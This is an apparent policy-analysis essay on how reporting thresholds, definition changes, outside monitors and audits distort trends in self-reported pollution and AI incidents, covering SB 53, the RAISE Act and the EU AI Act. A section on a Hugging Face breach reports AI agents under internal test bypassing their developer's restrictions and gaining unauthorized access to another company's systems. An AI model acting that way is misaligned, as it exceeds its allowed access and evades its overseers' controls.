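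An analysis of US workplace injury cases found that the decline sped up in 1995 and again in 2001. Cases fell by 0.5 percent a year before 1995, by 3.1 percent a year until 2000, and by 8.3 percent a year after that. The researchers linked the 1995 change to OSHA's decision that year to collect employers' injury logs mainly by mail and rely less on seeing them on site. They linked the 2001 change to new record-keeping definitions. If the original trend had continued, there would have been about 408,000 fewer cases by 2003. The actual drop was 2.4 million, so they attributed the other 2 million, or 83 percent, to the changes in record-keeping.

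The 83 percent figure is uncertain because the original trend comes from only three years of data. The trend's 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 3 percent a year to a rise of 2 percent. If injuries had already been falling by 3 percent a year, that trend alone would have accounted for about 1.9 million fewer cases by 2003, and the rules would explain only a fifth of the drop.

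The second bend is also hard to date. The researchers assumed that the new definitions applied to injuries in 2001, when cases fell by 7.7 percent, but according to Wiatrowski, employers started using them in 2002. The US recession that began in 2001 could explain part of that year's fall.

The general conclusion has better support than the percentage. Hospital emergency departments treated an estimated 3.3 million work injuries in 1996 and 3.4 million in 2003, and a large real improvement should have lowered that count too.

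Reported injuries can also rise sharply after a new law. In Türkiye, they rose from 627 per 100,000 in 2012 to 2,864 in 2019, after a 2012 law on workplace health and safety. *Asymmetric impact of the 2012 Occupational Health and Safety Law* estimates an immediate increase of 584 per 100,000. It uses an interrupted time series, in which the analyst chooses a date in advance and measures how the level and slope of the data change at that date. This method suits AI incident reporting because the dates of new rules are public, but it can't separate a change in reporting from anything else that happened at the same time.

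### What AI laws count as an incident

The law requires an AI incident to be reported only if the developer or model meets a size threshold and the event meets a severity threshold.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act share a definition of a "critical safety incident", as Sidhu and colleagues explain. An earlier version of the New York law would have tied incidents to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. The shared definition has four categories:

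- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or their alteration or theft, leading to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or injury
- deception of the developer that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke it

The EU's AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents" instead, and its deadlines and coverage differ as well.

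| Law | What a company must report | Deadline | Who is covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | Large frontier developers, with annual revenue above $500 million |
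| EU, AI Act, Article 73 | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights obligations; serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death, 15 days otherwise | Providers of high-risk AI systems |

*New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) gives the New York deadline and revenue figure, and *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB-53)* (WilmerHale, 2025) gives California's compute threshold. In the EU, Article 55 separately requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The EU presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations pose this risk.

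### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing internally had gained unauthorized access to the systems of Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report the incident under California's definition.

Three of the four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury or, for a catastrophic risk, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over a billion dollars in damage. No such harm had occurred, so only the fourth category, deception, could apply. The agents had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions, but it was unclear whether they had tried to hide this from the company. The breach happened during a test, though arguably not one designed to provoke that behavior. The hardest condition to meet was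 a materially increased catastrophic risk, since the breach had caused limited financial harm and no injuries.

Arnold and Llerena object that a company may have to investigate an event to find out whether it meets these conditions, even though the purpose of a report is to prompt an investigation.

State officials also decided that the event fell outside the law. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on August 10 that it "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. His office defended the narrow rule, saying the law was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

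OpenAI did notify EU authorities, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 GovAI policy brief by Zaheed Kara. EU law may not have required the notification, since a company can notify a regulator as a precaution. Either way, an analyst with access to the EU's files would find a record of an event that is missing from California's mandatory reports.

A year without reports in California is therefore hard to interpret. Companies might have had no serious incidents, had serious incidents that fell outside the definition, or not reported incidents that met it. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

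OpenAI has since asked California to widen the law by requiring developers to monitor for conduct that could get past another company's security controls and expose its confidential information, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. If lawmakers agree, reports will probably rise the following year even if developers have become more careful. A newspaper that took the rise as evidence of worsening safety would be making the TRI mistake in reverse.

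### Models below the compute threshold

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier of what AI can do, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. If his figures count everything that California's SB 53 counts, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below the law's threshold.

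This doesn't imply that Anthropic was avoiding the law. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, which let developers get more from the same amount of computing. Any developer would want better algorithms, with or without a threshold.

California's definition of a "frontier model" could greatly reduce the number of reported incidents without any improvement in safety. Three of the state's four categories of reportable incident refer specifically to frontier models, which the law defines by training compute. Suppose a developer has one model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the law's threshold, and replaces it with a more efficient model below the threshold that is just as capable, has as many users and fails just as often. Incidents with the new model would not fall under those three categories, so the developer's mandatory reports could drop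 to zero.

A plant that uses less of a chemical will usually release less of it, so releases from plants below a chemical reporting threshold are at least limited. Training compute, however, becomes a less reliable indicator of danger each year as developers learn to build the same capabilities with fewer operations. The EU's lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations covers more models but will become outdated in the same way.

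To address opposition, California's lawmakers narrowed the law's scope by excluding models below the compute threshold and raising the revenue at which a company becomes a "large frontier developer" from $100 million to $500 million, according to a California Assembly analysis. They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust some of the definitions by regulation. That power might have let the state respond to changes in efficiency without a new law.

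### Wider reporting and its costs

GovAI proposes that companies report near misses, and that mandatory reporting cover incidents during training, testing and internal use. According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, large developers normally send the state a summary every three months of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. This currently gives California only a partial view of internal use, because a risk assessment can leave out individual events. Arnold and Llerena add that a company has a reason to assess less if a reporting duty applies only when it carries out a risk assessment and the law sets no minimum standard for one.

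GovAI also wants the law to specify which data developers must preserve, to make it easier to trace an action to a particular AI agent, and to require independent investigations of the most serious events. Developers would have to plan how to fix failures, and regulators would check that they had done so. To encourage early and candid reports, GovAI suggests trying out safe harbors, which protect a company from some legal consequences if it comes forward.

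Most of these changes would raise the number of reported incidents without making any system more dangerous. Including near misses and internal use would raise *c*, and safe harbors would raise *r*, the chance that a noticed event is reported. A government that adopts them should say in advance that it expects the count to rise.

There is a good case for keeping some reporting threshold. In 2001 EPA lowered its threshold for lead to 100 pounds, the change that Zahran and colleagues later studied with digit tests. The number of plants reporting lead more than quadrupled, from 1,997 to 8,444, according to Bennear's 2004 version. But plants that hadn't reported the year before added only 33.5 million pounds to a total of 374 million, or about 9 percent. EPA put the cost of the first year's paperwork at $80 million.

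The small sources may still matter, since a little lead in a crowded neighborhood can do more harm than a lot at a remote mine. But each extra report takes up the regulator's time, and an AI company with hundreds of millions of users could produce a huge number of trivial ones. For example, investigators could not act on any of the 1.1 million reports that Amazon sent to NCMEC.

To limit the reporting burden, Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies could send a short notice first and the details later, report less urgent events periodically, and combine or anonymize some reports. Arnold and Llerena would reserve the most demanding disclosures for a narrow class of events and ask for only light reporting on the rest. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) also considers voluntary channels alongside mandatory thresholds, drawing on nine reporting systems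 in other safety-critical industries. A threshold is a sensible way to decide which events need a full report within days, but a regulator also needs at least a rough count of the events below it to measure a trend.

### Correcting the trend

The most direct correction is to recompute earlier years under the new rules. The Bureau of Labor Statistics couldn't do this in 2002, but an AI developer that has kept its incident logs can reclassify the old cases. This is a strong argument for GovAI's proposal on preserving data. If the old logs are gone, the developer can apply both definitions for one year. Suppose 1,000 events meet the old definition and 700 meet the new, narrower one. An analyst can multiply earlier totals by 0.7, provided the mix of events was similar in those years.

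Recomputing doesn't help when the set of reporting companies changes, so the analyst should also follow a fixed panel, meaning the same companies and kinds of model throughout the period. In the example of the 100 plants, the 50 still reporting after five years would show no change in releases, which is much closer to the true fall of 3 percent than to the reported fall of 50 percent. A panel can also mislead, because it leaves out any real cuts by companies that dropped out. Bennear therefore recommends checking whether a policy's effect appears in both the full sample and the panel, and treating the number of chemicals each plant reports as a separate outcome.

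She also shows why dividing by the number of reports doesn't solve the problem. A plant that releases 200, 200 and 150 pounds of three chemicals averages 183 pounds per chemical. If one of the 200-pound chemicals drops below the reporting threshold, the average falls to 175, even though the other two releases haven't changed. The average number of people harmed per reported AI incident could fall in the same way.

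A simple test is to carry forward the last reported figure for every company that stops reporting. If the total still falls, the improvement was probably real, though smaller than it appeared. Regulators could also copy the Massachusetts form and ask each company that stops reporting a type of incident why it stopped. They should make the question compulsory, since two-thirds of the cases in Massachusetts went unexplained.

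Auditors can also sample incidents that fall below the reporting threshold. Suppose a developer reports 100 incidents and has another 20,000 in its internal log that it judged too minor to report. An auditor picks 400 of these at random and finds that 12, or 3 percent, were in fact reportable. This suggests that the full log contains about 600 unreported incidents, with a plausible range of roughly 300 to 1,000, so the published total was several times too low. Reading 400 cases would take a small team a few weeks. If the auditor repeats the exercise each year with the same definition, they can compare any fall in the reported count with the change in the estimated number of unreported incidents.

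## Checking self-reports against independent instruments

Tests for odd digits, bunching and threshold effects use figures that companies supply, so someone has to measure the pollution itself to find out whether it has fallen. An independent measurement is a measurement of the same quantity made by someone the reporting party neither controls nor pays.

A cheaper check would use a plant's own accounts, subtracting the chemicals that left in its products from the chemicals it bought. The National Academies' *Accuracy of Toxic Chemical Release Estimates* explains why this rarely works. One plant made 5 million pounds of ethylene a day and could account for all but about 1 percent of it. That left a possible error of 50,000 pounds a day, while its actual emissions were about 191 pounds. In another case, the accounts of two plants balanced to within 1 percent but implied emissions of minus 189,000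 pounds. The National Academies committee concluded that direct measurement was best, although some chemicals might lack a satisfactory method.

### Toxic releases and EPA's air monitors

*Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the air emissions that plants reported to the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) with chemical concentrations at EPA pollution monitors. The large drops that plants reported were "not always matched by similar reductions" at the monitors.

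A mismatch can have innocent causes, because the two sources measure different things. The TRI records how many pounds of a chemical leave a plant in a year, while a monitor records how much of it is in the air at one spot. A simple model connects them:

*C* = *kE* + *B*

Here *C* is the concentration at the monitor, *E* is the emissions of the reporting plants, and *B* is the contribution from other sources, such as traffic and plants below the reporting threshold. The factor *k* depends on the wind and the monitor's distance from the plants.

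Suppose plants report a 50 percent fall in emissions, but the monitor's reading falls by only 20 percent, from 80 units to 64. If the plants were the only source of the chemical, their emissions fell by 20 percent and they exaggerated the improvement. But if traffic contributed a constant 48 units, the plants' contribution fell from 32 units to 16, which is the 50 percent they reported.

The effects of wind should largely average out over many plants and several years. Other sources of the same chemical are a harder problem because their emissions can grow or shrink steadily, and averaging doesn't remove that trend. An analyst can reduce their influence by choosing chemicals with few other sources and monitors close to the plants.

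De Marchi and Hamilton also compared first digits, which avoids converting pounds into concentrations. Where the monitor readings had the declining pattern that Benford's law predicts, they expected the plants' reports to have a similar one. The reports for lead and nitric acid did not, so the researchers concluded that plants were not accurately estimating their emissions of these two heavily regulated chemicals.

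Using the monitors as a benchmark partly answers the objection that some chemicals may never follow Benford's law. But the monitors measure concentrations, which are emissions diluted by a factor that changes with the weather, and multiplying by a varying factor pushes digits toward the law. The monitor readings might therefore follow it even if most plants truly released about 500 pounds. The digits also can't show how many pounds of lead and nitric acid the plants left out. Zahran and colleagues later found that lead reporting improved after the 2001 rule.

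### Aircraft over the oil sands

Researchers can measure a plant's emissions separately from those of other sources by flying an aircraft around it. In 2018 a Canadian government research plane flew around oil sands operations in Alberta, where companies extract bitumen, a very heavy form of petroleum. It circled each site at several heights, and researchers calculated the site's emissions by subtracting the carbon the wind carried in on one side from the carbon it carried out on the other.

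*Total organic carbon measurements reveal major gaps in petrochemical emissions reporting* (He, Ditto and colleagues, 2024) used these flights to measure all the organic carbon gases except methane. Most surveys look only for specific compounds and miss any others. The plane instead passed one stream of air over a hot platinum catalyst, which turned every carbon compound into carbon dioxide, and left a second stream untreated. Subtracting the carbon dioxide, carbon monoxide and methane measured in the untreated stream from the carbon dioxide in the treated one gave the total carbon in all other compounds.

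At the three surface mines with the highest emissions, the measured amounts were 20 to 64 times what the companies had reported. The supplement by He and colleagues also shows an even wider gap at sites that extract bitumen from deep underground.

| Site | Estimate from flights (tonnes of carbon a year) | Reported (tonnes of carbon a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Syncrude Mildred Lake (surface mine) | 500,000 ± 200,000 | 7,704 |
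| Suncor (surface mine) | 250,000 ± 140,000 | 12,410 |
| Canadian Natural Resources (surface mine) | 170,000 ± 60,000 | 8,356 |
| Suncor Firebag (underground extraction) | 150,000 ± 60,000 | 267 |

Together, the sites emitted about 1.59 million tonnes of carbon a year, more than the 1.40 million tonnes that Canada's national inventory listed for all human sources in the country.

The yearly estimates are less certain than the measurements. Each circuit took only an hour or two in the afternoon, so He and colleagues had to scale up the results to a full year. They measured the ratio of organic carbon to nitrogen oxides, which engines and boilers produce, and multiplied it by the nitrogen oxides that the companies reported for the year. The estimates therefore rely partly on self-reports, though satellite data agree well with the reported nitrogen oxides. Multiplying the hourly measurements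 by the hours in a year gave results within a factor of three of these estimates. Even if the true emissions were a third of the estimates, the three surface mines would have emitted at least six times what they reported.

Much of the gap came from compounds that companies didn't count. In concentrated plumes, about 60 percent of the carbon was in heavier compounds, which evaporate less easily than the ones companies usually measure. Canadian rules required oil sands operators to report these compounds as "analytically unresolved hydrocarbon", but only a few did so in 2018, and they reported at most 2,600 tonnes. By 2021 the figure was as much as 15,000 tonnes, still about 1 percent of the measured total. Anyone who relied on the register alone could have mistaken this better reporting for a nearly sixfold rise in pollution.

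Some of the carbon may have come from dried tailings, which were not a recognized source of these gases. Tailings are a waste mixture of water, sand, clay and leftover bitumen from surface mines, and operators dry some of it to shrink their waste ponds. When He et al. dried tailings in the laboratory, emissions of the heavier compounds were almost 14 times as high on the fourth day as after 24 hours, because the water had been holding the compounds in. They estimate that drying could release on the order of 100,000 tonnes of carbon a year across the industry. A company could leave out this source and still believe its report was complete.

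These omissions differ from false reporting. An auditor checking the company's arithmetic might find no errors, and a fine for lying would be the wrong remedy. The regulator would need to enforce reporting of heavier compounds and add dried tailings to the list of sources.

But the heavier compounds can't explain the whole gap. The lighter compounds made up roughly 36 percent of the carbon in concentrated plumes. If the same share applied to a mine that emitted 20 times the reported amount, its emissions of lighter compounds alone would be about seven times the reported amount. This calculation is rough because the mix varied widely, but it suggests that companies also underestimated the lighter compounds, which they did count.

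The flights can't show whether the companies used poor estimation methods or knowingly reported figures that were too low. The companies' reports also don't identify which part of a site is responsible. CELA's *Direct Measurement of Tailings Pond Emissions is Reasonable* (2026) criticizes the reports for combining the ponds with everything else in a single site total.

The flights also covered only one spring and summer, so they show an error in the level of reported emissions but do not test the trend. That would require repeated flights.

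### Polluting when the monitors are off

EPA sets US air quality standards, but state and local governments run most of the monitors that test compliance. If a county's air doesn't meet the standards, its factories face stricter rules and the area can lose federal highway money. These governments therefore have a stake in their own counties' readings, though not in whether a particular plant's toxic release report is correct.

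Many monitors for particle pollution run only one day in six, which costs about $21,000 a year per site, compared with $41,000 for daily monitoring. EPA publishes each full year's dates in advance.

In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite data to find out what happened on the other five days. A NASA instrument estimates particle levels from how the particles scatter and absorb sunlight. It is cruder than a ground monitor because it covers the whole column of air, averages over squares 10 kilometers across, and passes over only once a day, at about 10:30 in the morning. But these weaknesses are the same whether or not the ground monitor is running.

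The schedule also makes the comparison unusually clean. Weather doesn't follow a six-day cycle, and neither does business. Because the week has seven days, monitored days fall equally often on Mondays, Tuesdays and every other day. Zou could therefore estimate the effect of the schedule with a simple regression:

ln *A*ₛₜ = *β* × *Off*ₛₜ + controls + *ε*ₛₜ

Here *A*ₛₜ is the satellite's particle measure at site *s* on day *t*, and *Off*ₛₜ is 1 on days without monitoring and 0 otherwise. The coefficient *β* is approximately the percentage difference in pollution between unmonitored and monitored days. The controls cover season, day of the week, site and weather, but leaving them out made little difference.

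Across 1,193 sites from 2001 to 2013, the air was 1.6 percent more polluted on unmonitored days, a gap about as large as the one between weekdays and weekends. Zou found no such gap at sites with daily monitoring, or at more than 800 sites that mostly followed the six-day schedule but measured pollutants with no legal limit. When a six-day monitor closed permanently, the gap around it disappeared.

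The gap was much larger than average when a county was at risk of failing the annual standard of 15 micrograms of fine particles per cubic meter. It was more than 7 percent after a month above that level, and there was no gap when pollution was far below it.

A 1.6 percent gap can change a county's status. If a county's true average is 15.1 and the percentage gap in the satellite data also holds at ground level, its monitor will record an average of about 14.9, just under the limit.

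When monitors closed, pollution rose on days when they would have taken readings and barely changed on other days. Polluters had apparently been cutting emissions on monitored days, so the readings were accurate for those days but did not represent the others.

Zou suspects that local governments helped coordinate the cuts, since few factories would know when a county was close to the limit. He found that officials were 10 percent more likely to issue public air quality warnings, which ask residents to drive less and save energy, on monitored days. The increase accounts for only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings he studied, and it isn't direct evidence that officials coordinated with factories. Large gaps were also more common in counties with many wood product manufacturers. These plants run at about 60 percent of capacity, so they can easily move production to another day.

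### Monitors that miss the worst days

Daily monitoring doesn't solve the problem if the operator can switch the monitor off. In September 2013, officials closed two of the three lanes from Fort Lee, New Jersey, to the George Washington Bridge as political revenge, causing days of traffic jams. A fine-particle monitor on the roof of a Jersey City firehouse collected no data from September 6 to 18, its longest gap since it was installed a decade earlier. EPA blamed an equipment malfunction. The gap began three days before the lanes closed, so the timing could have been a coincidence.

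Federal rules make it possible for operators of pollution monitors to skip high-pollution days. A monitor can typically miss up to 25 percent of its required data each quarter, and regulators leave the missing days out of the average. Suppose a monitor would record 13 micrograms per cubic meter on 80 days and 35 on the other 10. Its average for the quarter would be 15.4. If it misses those 10 days, its average falls to 13, and it has still collected 89 percent of its required data.

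Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested whether monitors were more likely to miss days that officials expected to be bad. Local agencies issue pollution alerts based on their own forecasts, so the alerts reveal what officials expected. For each monitor, Mu and colleagues calculated the capture rate, which is the share of scheduled days with data, and compared two averages:

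*T* = capture rate within 3 days of an alert − capture rate 11 to 30 days before or after it

The Jersey City monitor had 21 separate alerts from 2007 to 2014. Its capture rate was normally 88 percent, but it fell by 10.1 percentage points within three days of an alert and by 28.6 points on the alert day and the day before. To test whether this could be chance, Mu and colleagues assigned the 21 alerts to random dates 5,000 times. Only 1.4 percent of these trials produced a difference as large in either direction.

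Mu and colleagues then tested 1,359 monitors for six pollutants in 167 counties. By chance, about 68 monitors would have p-values below the usual 5 percent significance level. The study found more low p-values than chance would produce, and used a stricter procedure to select monitors for closer attention. The selected monitors formed clusters in at least 14 metropolitan areas, although the procedure ignored location. Random equipment failures would be unlikely to produce such clusters. Within the same state, a monitor was also 64 percent more likely to be selected if its county was already violating the air standards.

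EPA officials who saw Mu and colleagues' results suggested that agencies might be taking monitors offline for maintenance to prepare for the coming pollution. Mu and colleagues reply that this would have made the monitors miss the peaks they were meant to record. Bad weather also seems an unlikely cause, since three kinds of machine-learning model failed to predict missing data from weather records. This evidence doesn't prove intent at any particular monitor, but the average comes out too low whether officials skip bad days deliberately or schedule maintenance badly.

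Mu and colleagues estimated the missing readings from other monitors within 20 miles, giving the closest ones the most weight. They could do this for about 39 percent of the missing fine-particle readings. At the selected monitors, estimated pollution was above 15 micrograms on 23 percent of the missing days and above the daily limit of 35 on 2.7 percent. Most missing days were therefore unremarkable, but very polluted days were more common among them than among the days with data.

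### What an outside instrument needs

The conditions for a useful outside check follow from a short calculation. Suppose the true amount of pollution is *T*, a company's reports capture a share *p* of it, and an outside instrument captures a share *m*. The reported amount is *R* = *pT* and the measured amount is *M* = *mT*, so:

*R* / *M* = *p* / *m*

The true amount cancels out, so if *m* stays constant, any change in the ratio must come from *p*, the company's reporting. For AI incidents, *p* is the product of the three reporting factors, *d* × *r* × *c*.

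The cancellation works only if the instrument and the reports cover the same quantity. EPA's monitors did not quite meet this condition, because they also detected chemicals from traffic and other sources. Checking a developer's internal incident log against a tally of AI failures from news stories has the same weakness, because the tally covers only failures that journalists learned about and may include other companies' systems.

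An inaccurate instrument can still check a self-report if its errors are unrelated to what the reporter stands to gain. Zou's satellite data were crude, but their errors didn't depend on the monitoring calendar. Hiring an outside firm doesn't guarantee this kind of independence. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, studied a Chinese reform that moved control of air monitoring stations from local governments to firms chosen by the central government. Local governments then began buying more services from the firms that monitored them. Fisman and colleagues found that reported fine-particle pollution fell by 6 percent after such purchases, while satellite measures didn't change.

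The reporter also should not be able to predict or choose when the instrument runs. Random dates would help, but Zou notes that they are hard to arrange when staff must collect a monitor's filters and send them to a laboratory. More frequent measurement can also work. At sites that ran every third day, the gap was below 0.3 percent and not statistically significant, though Zou warns that some of these sites still showed gaming. An outside auditor of an AI developer could choose which weeks of logs to inspect only after those weeks had ended. The auditor should also investigate missing logs, especially if they coincide with a troubled product launch.

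Finally, the method has to stay the same over time, or *m* will change. Suppose an upgraded sensor captures 60 percent of a pollutant instead of 50 percent. If true pollution falls by 17 percent that year, the measured amount will hardly change, and a company that honestly reports the improvement will seem to be exaggerating. The same could happen if an outside tester of AI models started grading answers more strictly. As with a change of definition, the remedy is to run both methods side by side for a while.

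## Whether audits make self-reports truthful

No outside instrument can count an AI developer's incidents the way a satellite can measure the particles over a city, so a regulator has to rely on what the developer reports and on auditors who search its records. Both the developer and the auditors may lose money by telling the truth.

### When a company reports its own failures

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, modeled the decision to report as a comparison of two costs. Arun Malik had independently published a model of self-reported pollution a year earlier. A company that has caused harm reports it if:

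*s* ≤ *q* × *F*

Here *s* is what the company loses by reporting an event, *q* is the chance that the regulator discovers an event the company has hidden, and *F* is the penalty for hiding it. Kaplow and Shavell had legal penalties in mind for *s*, but it can also include lost customers and bad publicity.

Suppose an AI developer learns that its chatbot has exposed users' private conversations. Reporting this would cost $5 million in lost business. The penalty for hiding it is $1 million and the regulator has a 20 percent chance of finding out, so hiding it costs $200,000 on average, and the developer stays silent. More audits alone wouldn't change that decision, because even certain discovery would cost only $1 million. With a 20 percent chance of discovery, the penalty would have to exceed $25 million to make reporting cheaper than hiding.

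This is somewhat too pessimistic, since customers would probably also leave a company caught hiding a leak. If discovery brought the same $5 million loss on top of the $1 million penalty, hiding would cost an average of 20 percent of $6 million, or $1.2 million. The developer would still stay silent, but it would report if the chance of discovery rose above about 83 percent or the penalty rose above $20 million.

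Raising the penalty for reported events can reduce reports without preventing any events. A company will choose the cheaper of reporting an event, which costs *s*, and hiding it, which costs *qF* on average. The smaller of the two determines how much the company will spend on prevention. Suppose a company has 100 events a year, and reporting one costs $200,000, the same as the average cost of hiding one and just low enough for the company to report them all. Lawmakers then double the cost of reporting to $400,000. The company starts hiding its events, which still costs $200,000 each on average, so it has no more reason to prevent them than before. It still has 100 events a year, but the public record includes only the 20 that the regulator discovers.

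Better discovery can have the opposite effect. Suppose reporting an event costs $500,000 and the penalty for hiding one is again $1 million. With a 20 percent chance of discovery, the company hides its 100 events and the record shows 20. The regulator then hires more auditors and raises the chance to 60 percent. Hiding an event now costs $600,000 on average, so the company reports everything. Each event now costs it $500,000 instead of $200,000, so it has more reason to prevent them. If it cuts its events to 70, the record will rise from 20 to 70 even though the actual number of events has fallen by 30 percent.

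Kaplow and Shavell recommend setting the penalty for a reported event equal to the expected penalty for a hidden one. Companies then have the same incentive to avoid harm as they would without self-reporting, and the regulator saves the cost of investigating companies that report. The safe harbors that GovAI proposes for AI companies would also lower *s*. But a safe harbor that removed every negative consequence of reporting would also remove the incentive to prevent events.

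When harms differ in severity, the model implies that the regulator should most often examine companies that report nothing, and less often examine those that report minor harms. It should not examine companies that admit the worst harms, because they have nothing worse to hide. An auditor of AI incident logs would therefore spend more time on incidents the developer graded minor than on those it graded severe.

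Companies don't always report as the model predicts. Kaplow and Shavell suggest that the penalty reduction for coming forward is often too small, that some people underestimate the chance or size of a penalty, and that others don't know they have done anything wrong. Ignorance is a particular problem for AI, because a developer can't report a failure it hasn't noticed. If reporting is burdensome, the developer also has a reason not to look for failures. More audits could raise *r*, the share of noticed events that the developer reports, while *d*, the share of events it notices, stays low or falls.

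The chance of discovery also depends on how good the audits are. If a regulator audits 40 percent of companies and the auditors miss half of the hidden events, *q* is only 20 percent. An auditor who wants to keep a client may miss far more than half.

### The experiment in Gujarat

In 1996, a court in the Indian state of Gujarat introduced compulsory environmental audits for highly polluting plants. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution, and send the results to the state regulator. Many auditors apparently skipped some of the measurements. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost an estimated 40,000 rupees.

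Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. Their two-year experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half of the plants for a package of reforms:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
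- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced back-checks, in which they repeated 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of these plants, without warning the auditors or sending the results to the regulator. Duflo and colleagues then had, for both systems, an auditor's reading and a college's reading of the same pollutants at the same plants.

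Ordinary auditors reported many plants as just within the legal limit. For particles from boiler chimneys, 73 percent of their readings were between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, but only 19 percent of the back-checks at those plants fell in that range. 59 percent of the back-checks were over the limit, compared with 7 percent of the auditors' readings.

If plants had been controlling their emissions to stay just within the limit, the back-check readings would have clustered there too. The back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. Duflo and colleagues suggest that it was cheaper for auditors to write down a number just under the limit than to measure a very low one.

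Across all pollutants, the reforms cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. The table shows the average shares implied by the study's regression estimates.

| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Readings over the limit, according to back-checks | 44.3% | 38.5% |
| Readings over the limit, according to auditors | 15.5% | 33.1% |
| Gap | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

According to the back-checks, plants with reformed audits broke the limits slightly less often than the others, but a regulator who had only the auditors' figures would have thought they broke them twice as often.

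The reforms didn't end false reporting. Auditors in the reformed group still reported 39 percent of particle readings as just below the limit, compared with 14 percent in the back-checks.

Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both systems at once. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal under the reformed system, which suggests that its apparent effect was not only due to better auditors choosing to join it. A stricter comparison, which subtracts the back-check from each audit reading, gives a result in the same direction but is less certain because it uses far fewer readings (*p* = 0.12).

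### Did the plants pollute less?

About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants, including plants that had never filed an audit. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group (95 percent confidence interval about 0.02 to 0.41). Most of the improvement was in water pollution. The effect on air pollution was small and not statistically significant.

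The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, because the cuts in pollution came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants. Counting only violations would therefore have missed the improvement. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for the dirtiest plants. More than 70 percent of readings above ten times the limit led to a closure warning or an order to cut off utilities, compared with less than 10 percent of readings up to one and a half times the limit. A plant slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest audit.

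This result is less secure than the one about false reports because it depends partly on a few plants in the ordinary group with extremely high readings. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1 percent of readings, the estimated reduction fell from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. They argue that the high readings were genuine, since those plants had histories of violations and other samples from them were also very dirty.

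The experiment also can't show how much each reform contributed, because the plants received them all together. Duflo and colleagues explain why the reforms might work badly alone. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with back-checks. Without back-checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still report the same false numbers, perhaps in return for a payment from the plant.

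Of the individual reforms, the bonus for accuracy has the best evidence. Reported pollution in the reformed group jumped by 0.26 standard deviations, relative to the ordinary group, at the start of the second year, when the bonus began. This suggests the bonus made auditors more honest, but the researchers didn't randomize it, so something else that changed that year could have contributed.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reforms cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300. The reforms would be harder to apply to AI developers, because an auditor may need months to learn a company's systems. For complex audits, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning the same auditor for longer than a year. They also warn that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors.

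### Random inspections in Norway

Norway's environmental agency ran a smaller experiment that compared companies' self-reports with inspectors' findings. It covered about 2,000 firms that imported goods from Asia, such as toys and electronics. Some of these goods contained hazardous substances. The agency had barely enforced the rules for such goods before 2007 and knew little about which firms were breaking the rules, so it chose at random which firms to audit.

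In *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations*, Telle (2012) analyzed 534 of these audits from 2008 to 2010. In 420 of them, the firm filled in a form about its own compliance and mailed it to the agency. In the other 114, an inspector visited and filled in the same form. Agency staff then read the forms and decided whether each firm had broken the rules.

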